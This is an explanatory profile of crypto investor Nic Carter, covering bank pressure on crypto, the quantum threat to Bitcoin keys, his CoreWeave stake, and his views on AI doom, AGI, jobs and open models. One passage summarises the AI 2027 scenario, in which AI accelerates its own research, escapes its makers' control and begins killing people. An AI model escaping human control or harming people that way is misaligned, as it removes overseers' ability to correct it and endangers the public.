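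The best evidence came out at about the same time. A lawsuit backed by the crypto exchange Coinbase had forced the FDIC to release letters from 2022 and 2023 in which its staff asked banks to pause or not expand crypto activities. In February 2025 the agency's new acting head, Travis Hill, published 175 more documents and said the agency had almost always resisted banks' requests. House and Senate committees held hearings that month. In April the Fed and the FDIC withdrew the January 2023 statement, and in December Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee issued a report endorsing Carter's account.

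The letters support much of what Carter had claimed. FDIC staff did pressure banks, but privately, whereas Carter had written that this time everything was happening "in plain sight". Most of the letters concern products that banks wanted to offer, such as bitcoin trading for customers, and they don't establish that anyone in the White House directed a plan across agencies. Carter says on his website that he "broke" the story. He was early and named it, but the events he listed were already public.

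### Quantum computers and Bitcoin's keys

In 2018 Carter helped make a set of twelve-sided novelty dice for Bitcoiners, with a popular worry about Bitcoin on each face. He told The Delphi Podcast that quantum computing appeared on the second edition because he had run out of other worries. By October 2025 he was calling quantum computing the biggest risk to Bitcoin, according to CoinDesk's *Quantum Computing Is 'Biggest Risk to Bitcoin,' Says Coin Metrics Co-Founder* (2025).

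The danger is to the signatures that prove ownership. A bitcoin owner has a private key, which is a very large secret number *k*. The matching public key is a point *P* on a curve, obtained by adding a fixed, publicly known point *G* to itself *k* times:

P = kG

Going from *k* to *P* is easy. To get back from *P* to *k*, an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 steps, which is hopeless. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a shortcut for quantum computers. Anyone who knows *G* and *P* can choose two numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculate

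aG + bP = (a + bk)G

The answer stays the same if *a* goes up by *k*, the secret key, and *b* goes down by 1, so the results repeat in a pattern that depends on *k*. Suppose *k* is 4 and the curve is so small that counting starts again after 11 points. The pairs (0, 3), (4, 2) and (8, 1) all give 12G, which is the same point as *G*, and the first number rises by *k* each time. With real keys, the pattern is far too long to find by trial and error. A quantum computer can put all the pairs into one combined state and make the parts that don't fit the pattern cancel out, as waves do. Carter notes in *Bitcoin and the Quantum Problem* that this is different from trying every key at once.

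Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are fragile, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Carter wrote in late 2025 that breaking a key would take 1,500 to 2,000 logical qubits and perhaps 10 million physical ones. The best machines had about a dozen logical qubits and about 1,000 physical ones.

Most bitcoin addresses give some protection because they contain only a hash, a scrambled version of the public key that quantum computers can't realistically undo. But spending from an address reveals the key. If somebody with 1,000 bitcoin at one address spends 1 and leaves the rest there, the remaining 999 are exposed. When Carter wrote, about 4.8 million bitcoin were exposed through reused addresses. Another 1.9 million were in address types that display a public key from the start, including the early coins thought to belong to Bitcoin's creator,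 Satoshi Nakamoto. Together these made up a third of all bitcoin. The figures are from Project Eleven, in which Castle Island has invested, but the security engineer Jameson Lopp used a different tracker and got a similar share, 34.6%.

Bitcoin's developers can add a new kind of signature, but owners have to move their coins to use it, and Satoshi has apparently not touched these coins since Bitcoin's early days. Bitcoiners could leave them for the first thief with a powerful enough computer, or agree to freeze them and break the rule that nobody can take another person's coins. Carter suggests that the US government, or a company acting for it, should recover them before a thief can and hold them in trust in case Satoshi reappears.

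His case for starting now depends on how long an upgrade takes and how little warning there may be. Bitcoin has had only two major upgrades in ten years. On Bankless' *Bitcoin Has 3 Years to Survive* (2026), he disputed an assumption he attributed to the bitcoin investor Michael Saylor, that there would be clear warning. He argued that progress might come in a jump once engineers get error correction working at scale, and that a government with a code-breaking machine would keep quiet about it. He compares the present with 1939, when physicists began to hold back their results on nuclear fission.

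Research published in spring 2026 helped his argument. Bankless reported that a Google paper had cut the estimated number of physical qubits needed for an attack by a factor of about 20, and the estimated time to nine minutes. Bitcoin adds a new batch of transactions about every ten minutes, so a thief that fast might sometimes be able to steal coins while a payment was waiting to be confirmed. A second paper, from Oratomic and Caltech, suggested that 10,000 qubits of another type, made from atoms, might be enough. The largest existing array of that type has about 6,000, but holding that many atoms in place is much easier than calculating reliably with them.

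Before the Google paper came out, Carter said on Delphi that a quantum computer had a 70 to 80% chance of breaking Bitcoin's cryptography by 2035, and a 25 to 30% chance by 2030. A few months after his Delphi appearance, he put the 2035 figure "closer to 90" on Threadguy Live. He gave no calculation for these estimates. On Delphi he pointed to the roughly $10 billion that investors had put into quantum computing in 2025, though he said only part of that was a bet on breaking Bitcoin. He had also talked to more than a dozen physicists. The percentages are an informed investor's guesses, and it is reasonable to take his general warning more seriously than the specific numbers.

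Developers initially gave Carter little encouragement. He compiled an index of their public statements, and Bitcoin News' *Nic Carter Maps Developer Views on Quantum Threats to Bitcoin Security* reported that most dismissed any near-term threat. The disagreement has since narrowed. Neha Narula, who leads MIT's research group on digital currency, is clear that Bitcoin needs changes to its code and to everyone's wallets. Narula (2026), in *bitcoin and quantum computing*, is unsure when a quantum computer capable of threatening Bitcoin might arrive and which upgrade would have the fewest drawbacks. Upgrading in haste would have drawbacks because the older replacement signatures are bulky and the newer ones have had less testing.

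On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Adam Back, who runs the bitcoin company Blockstream, replied that encrypted data might need it but that signatures seemed less urgent, according to EconoTimes' *Adam Back Questions NSA Push for Quantum-Resistant Standards* (2026). There is some logic to this, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, while forging signatures requires a quantum computer that doesn't exist yet. The distinction is less reassuring for Bitcoin, because millions of owners would have to move their coins before such a computer is built.

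CoinLab's *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures top priority* (2026) reports that nine other developers, including Pieter Wuille, promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027. In the spring, Carter had said an upgrade could come together quickly if about five of the most trusted developers called for one, and he named Wuille first. CoinLab links the pledge to the government's remarks. Carter probably deserves some credit for the earlier change of mood, since his posts on the subject had drawn millions of views, but developers such as Lopp were also making the case.

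Carter's critics say he is frightening people into buying what he sells. He sits on the board of Project Eleven, which plans to help crypto owners move to quantum-safe wallets, and he also holds a quantum computing fund. He disclosed the investments in his essay, and told Delphi that he is a venture capitalist and invests in what he believes. That is a fair answer, but he still has an incentive to make the problem sound urgent. He also has an incentive not to, because he owns bitcoin and a successful scare would lower its price. He told Delphi that he might sell if developers had not mobilised within a year, and that spring he said he still hadn't sold any.

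### How Carter argues

In his quantum essay, Carter describes himself as "an information retailer, not a wholesaler", and much of his best work collects what is already public. His list of bank decisions and his index of developers' statements are useful because readers can check each entry. His reasoning is usually weaker when he infers a single plan from a series of events.

Carter also tends to accept his opponents' basic facts and dispute what follows from them. He agrees that Bitcoin uses a lot of electricity and that no existing machine can break its keys. This makes him more persuasive than writers who deny such facts, but it shifts the argument to questions that can't be settled with figures alone, such as what Bitcoin is worth to people or how much caution a remote disaster justifies.

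Carter is less generous about why people disagree with him. In his 2021 essay on Scotland, he wrote that central bankers "lie and misrepresent" the history of private money, and he has accused the New York Times of Lysenkoism. On Threadguy Live he offered a kinder theory about Bitcoiners who are complacent about quantum computers. He argued that anyone who took earlier warnings seriously, whether about Bitcoin's energy use or Chinese control, would have sold and left, so the people who remain are the ones who ignore warnings. The theory is clever, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about quantum computers, and Carter himself has stayed in Bitcoin after spending years rebutting the warnings about energy.

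## How Carter came to comment on AI and effective altruism

Carter's enthusiasm for proof of work, the energy-intensive contest that secures Bitcoin, also led him to AI. Ethereum used the same method until 2022, and Carter recalled on Threadguy Live that he had argued on Reddit for keeping it. Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, who were mining ether on graphics chips (GPUs), took the same side, and the three became friends. When Venturo and McBee's company, CoreWeave, first raised money, Carter bought a stake with his own money, his first angel investment. He has since made about 50.

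### From mining ether to renting out chips

CoreWeave's founders came to mining from finance. Runtime, a technology news site, quotes a 2021 blog post in which the chief executive, Michael Intrator, describes buying their first GPU in 2016 and setting it up on a pool table in a Manhattan office. At the time, Intrator and Venturo worked for an investment company that bet on natural gas prices.

Carter recalls that the first funding round valued CoreWeave at about $30 million. He placed the round roughly eight years before the spring 2026 interview, which would make it 2018, the year he and Walsh started Castle Island. According to TBPN Digest's *Nic Carter on CoreWeave's origin story, the crypto strategic reserve* (2025), a summary of an earlier interview, his father lent him part of the money. The founders pitched a plan, unrelated to AI, to rent idle chips to film studios and animators,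 who need a lot of computing power for computer-generated images.

Carter also took the deal to his fund, but the fund had soured on crypto mining and turned it down. He calls this the worst miss of his career, and TBPN Digest reports that he said the one cheque would have returned the first fund 50 times over. That figure is probably too high. A $1 million cheque, the top of the firm's usual range at the time, would have bought a thirtieth of CoreWeave, and that stake would have to be worth $1.5 billion to return a $30 million fund 50 times over.

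value of CoreWeave needed = 30 × $1.5 billion = $45 billion

CoreWeave has been worth about that much; Briefly's *CoreWeave's CEO says being 'nerdy' helped it pivot from crypto* put it at $43 billion. But the company sold new shares to later investors, which shrank every early holder's percentage, so Castle Island would have needed to invest much more.

AI turned out to be the better market. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, run on the same kind of chip. By 2019 one was running AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. CoreWeave's founders told Carter that the game was "hammering our servers". He tried it and thought it was the most incredible thing he had ever seen, though he now finds it mundane. Through CoreWeave he could see which AI applications were catching on three years before ChatGPT came out.

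Carter says Ethereum's move away from proof of work left CoreWeave with a lot of chips and no one to rent them to, until demand from AI arrived just in time. The dates don't quite fit. TBPN Digest places both events around 2019, but Ethereum didn't switch until September 2022, and CoreWeave had stopped mining ether long before that, according to Cointelegraph's *Former Ethereum miner CoreWeave raises $221M in Series B*. Ethereum's developers had announced the plan years ahead, so Carter may be remembering the threat of the switch rather than the switch itself.

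Intrator's version is calmer. He told Briefly that the company "weathered crypto winter really well" and immediately looked for other uses for its chips. A chief executive has reasons to make a change of business sound orderly, and an early investor has reasons to enjoy a story about luck. But they agree on the main point, as Intrator admitted to Fortune (2024) that when the founders were mining, they had no idea what the market would become and knew only that GPUs could do other jobs. Carter also credits the founders' engineering. They built large clusters of Nvidia chips that could work together on one task, which he says no big cloud company was doing at the time.

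### What he owns

CoreWeave went public in March 2025. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) reported that by late January 2026 the shares stood at $106, up 180% since the listing but well below their peak of about $184 in June 2025. Insiders had sold about $1.69 billion worth. Carter said that spring that he still owned most of his position.

Carter's other large holdings include TeraWulf and Cipher, two bitcoin miners that moved into AI data centres. He picked some of his shares by copying Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. Investment managers with at least $100 million in certain American securities must disclose those holdings in quarterly filings, where Carter noticed that Aschenbrenner had bought about $400 million of CoreWeave. He acknowledges that these filings come out months late and omit many derivatives. He has also disowned Aschenbrenner's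 more recent trades, which included bets on falling prices.

RoboStrategy is a smaller step outside crypto. It is a closed-end fund, so investors buy and sell its shares on an exchange instead of redeeming them from the fund. It is meant to let ordinary people invest in robotics companies that aren't publicly traded. Carter joined the board as an independent director, whose job is to oversee management, and his website lists RoboStrategy among his personal investments. He said he was not a robotics expert and hoped to learn.

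### Do the doomers mean it?

AI doom is the prediction that advanced AI will probably kill or disempower humanity, and p(doom) is the probability a person assigns to that outcome. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, opponents coined the label "AI doomer", and many of the people it describes dislike it.

In his best-known argument on the subject, posted on X in May 2025, Carter observed that people who expect AI to end humanity within three years don't run up large debts or take wild risks. Someone who expected the world to end before a debt came due would have little reason not to borrow. Blockchain.News' *Nic Carter Questions AI Doom Predictions* (2025) paraphrases the post as questioning whether these people believe their own forecasts.

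The answer depends on the odds of doom. Suppose someone borrows $100,000 at 8% a year and must repay it all after three years. They will repay about $126,000, or nothing if doom comes first.

expected repayment = (1 − chance of doom within three years) × $126,000

| Chance of doom within three years | Expected repayment |
|---|---|
| 10% | $113,400 |
| 20% | $100,800 |
| 50% | $63,000 |
| 90% | $12,600 |

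At a 20% chance of doom, the loan costs about nothing on average. But in four cases out of five, the borrower is alive, has spent the money and owes $126,000. Few people would want that bet, because the debt would probably hurt them more than the extra spending would help. The argument is strong only against someone who thinks doom is very likely and very near.

Many doomers don't think doom is imminent. A p(doom) usually has no deadline. Liron Shapira, who campaigns on the issue, puts his at 50% but gives doom about a 10% chance in the next year or perhaps two. At those odds, he should expect to lose money on a two-year loan.

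Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gives another reason to stay out of debt. He writes on thezvi that in some futures where AI changes everything and people survive, it is "very important that you start with capital". Carter should find this persuasive, because he expects AI to reward people who own capital and hurt those who live on wages. Someone who had borrowed and spent heavily would start out worst off in that economy.

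Carter doesn't pass his own test either, since he thinks quantum computers will very probably break Bitcoin's cryptography but hasn't sold his bitcoin. He reasonably explains that Bitcoin may upgrade in time. Someone who fears AI can also hope that people will solve the problem, and can work on it instead of borrowing. Even if every doomer were insincere, AI could still be dangerous.

### Talk of a bubble

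Later in 2025 Carter criticized a different group of pessimists, those who thought AI shares were overpriced. In August, according to Blockchain.News, he dismissed claims that the market had peaked, calling them a second "Deepseek moment", a reference to the sell-off that January after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. In November, Blockchain.News reported, he said that much of the talk of an AI bubble came from people who hoped President Trump's economic agenda would fail, and that their fear could bring about the slump they predicted.

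Some of them may have had that motive, but investors also had ordinary business reasons for doubt. The investment firm Kerrisdale Capital called CoreWeave "a debt-fueled GPU rental business with no moat", meaning it had nothing to keep competitors out. Readers can check that claim against CoreWeave's accounts, whatever the politics of Kerrisdale's staff.

Carter has been more candid about his own motives. On Threadguy Live he said he had stayed bullish when everyone else was calling the spending on data centres a bubble, and added that "maybe it was self-serving", because he owned so many of the companies involved. He loses money if the sceptics are right. That doesn't make him wrong, and he was using language models and holding CoreWeave shares years before either was fashionable.

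### AGI arrives and nothing happens

In spring 2026 Carter argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived in December 2025. He defines AGI as a model good enough to do most white-collar tasks. His evidence was that models had improved, especially in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and that companies' use of AI had risen sharply in autumn 2025.

Others noticed the jump at the time. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written discussion that included the investor Michael Burry, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that anyone who had last tried these models in November was now "wildly miscalibrated". Clark has a commercial interest in AI, but his description matches Carter's dating. Whether the result counts as AGI depends on the definition, and Carter's is less demanding than many others. He also insists that a model can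 be generally intelligent without deserving any special moral status or making people worthless.

Carter concluded, "We have AGI, we've had AGI, and the world is unchanged." He thought people refused to admit this because they had read too much "rationalist science fiction". The rationalists are a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes as trying to help people make good decisions and reach true beliefs. Yudkowsky is also the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. Carter said he had never expected an apocalypse and that events were proving him right.

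It is too early to know whether Yudkowsky is right, because his warning is about machines far more capable than people, not software that can do office work. Carter also mentioned *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI companies use AI to speed up their own research until they lose control of it. In the darker of its two endings, AI starts killing people in 2030. Carter acknowledged that the scenario still had a year to play out.

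Some events since then look more like the early part of that story than like an unchanged world. METR, an independent AI testing organisation, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind.

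Carter had expected some of this. In the same interview he predicted a hard year for decentralised finance (lending and trading run by software on blockchains), in which AI would help attackers exploit perhaps one or two thousand bugs before the survivors became very secure. That forecast is hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing has changed. The claim holds up better for the economy as a whole. American output per hour grew only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which was at the low end of the range of growth over the previous two years.

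### Jobs

Carter is much more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about its threat to human survival. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that 30% of white-collar jobs were at imminent risk, including his own. He also thinks many white-collar jobs are "fake", and wondered aloud what the 5,000 people at DocuSign, which makes software for signing documents, do all day.

Carter had two replies to people who expect workers to adapt. He said retraining has a poor record, since nobody turned coal miners into software engineers. He also said that if AI automates all thinking work, people will have few new jobs to move into, and he could think only of massage therapists, stage actors and dog walkers.

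The interviewer had asked about a widely discussed scenario from the research firm Citrini, in which AI works so well that mass layoffs drag down the economy. Carter said he somewhat agreed with it. Westenberg, drawing on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, argues in *Everything is (going to be) awesome* that such forecasts treat the future as today's economy with the workers removed, and leave out what people will do with the money and time that AI saves. Thompson expects people to keep paying for work because a human does it.

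Carter's short list fits that argument rather well, because people prefer to get massage and live theatre from other people. But Thompson's view also requires demand for such work to grow enormously, and quickly enough to help accountants and paralegals who lose their jobs in the meantime. Carter doubts that it will, and neither he nor Westenberg can point to a comparable case, since earlier machines didn't replace most kinds of thinking at once.

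Carter thinks politics may slow AI down. He credits Marc Andreessen with the point that doctors, lawyers and other well-organised professions will ask the government to keep AI out of their work. He expects environmentalists and people who live near new data centres to side with them, and graduates who can't find the careers they trained for to move to the left. This resistance might save jobs, though he regards it as inefficient. He also expects taxes on capital to rise under either party, including through the loss of tax rules that benefit him.

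### Models that people run themselves

Carter uses Anthropic's model Claude for eight hours a day, by his own (presumably loose) estimate. He still thinks it would be "really, really bad" if Anthropic and OpenAI ended up controlling everything, and he likes the prospect of a dominant Chinese model even less. He wants open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

He also makes a practical argument, claiming that the leading companies' models cost 10 to 100 times as much as an equivalent open model on one's own hardware, so large firms will eventually keep their own chips on site instead of paying an AI company. The saving depends on how busy a firm can keep its chips and on what counts as equivalent, because the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. This is one opinion that his investments don't explain, since CoreWeave rents out chips in large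 data centres and would lose business if customers bought their own.

The main objection to open models is that nobody can withdraw them. A company that runs its own model can cut off a customer who uses it to break into computers, but it can't shut down a copy on somebody else's machine. The British agency found attackers using cheap open models in autumn 2026. Attackers were also using illegally resold access to closed models, so keeping a model closed is only a partial defence. Carter worries about the opposite danger, that a few companies could cut off anybody they liked, which closely resembles his complaint about banks.

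### Effective altruism

Carter has said much less on record about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and is a major funder of work on AI risk. The list of beliefs on his website doesn't mention it, and on Threadguy Live he criticized the rationalists, a group that overlaps with effective altruists but is not the same. Someone could think *AI 2027* absurd and still give money to effective altruism's malaria charities. The movement took shape around 2012, when Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* criticizes it for drawing people in with global poverty and then moving on to AI.

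The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 gave crypto investors an obvious occasion to attack effective altruism, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's most prominent donors. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a hostile account, traces the connection to a lunch with MacAskill in 2012. But in his best-known article from the months after the collapse, Carter blames bank regulators for crypto's troubles, not philanthropists.

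The subject came up again when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected that the listing had made many effective altruists and sympathisers on Anthropic's staff very rich. That spring, Carter had worried instead about how much control Anthropic might gain, a concern that applies equally to OpenAI.

Carter calls Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) the best thing anyone has written about AI, which is another reason not to assume that he rejects everything these circles produce. The essay predicts AGI by about 2027 and machines far beyond human ability soon afterwards, and treats controlling them as an unsolved problem. Before joining OpenAI, Aschenbrenner worked at the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money on effective altruist principles.
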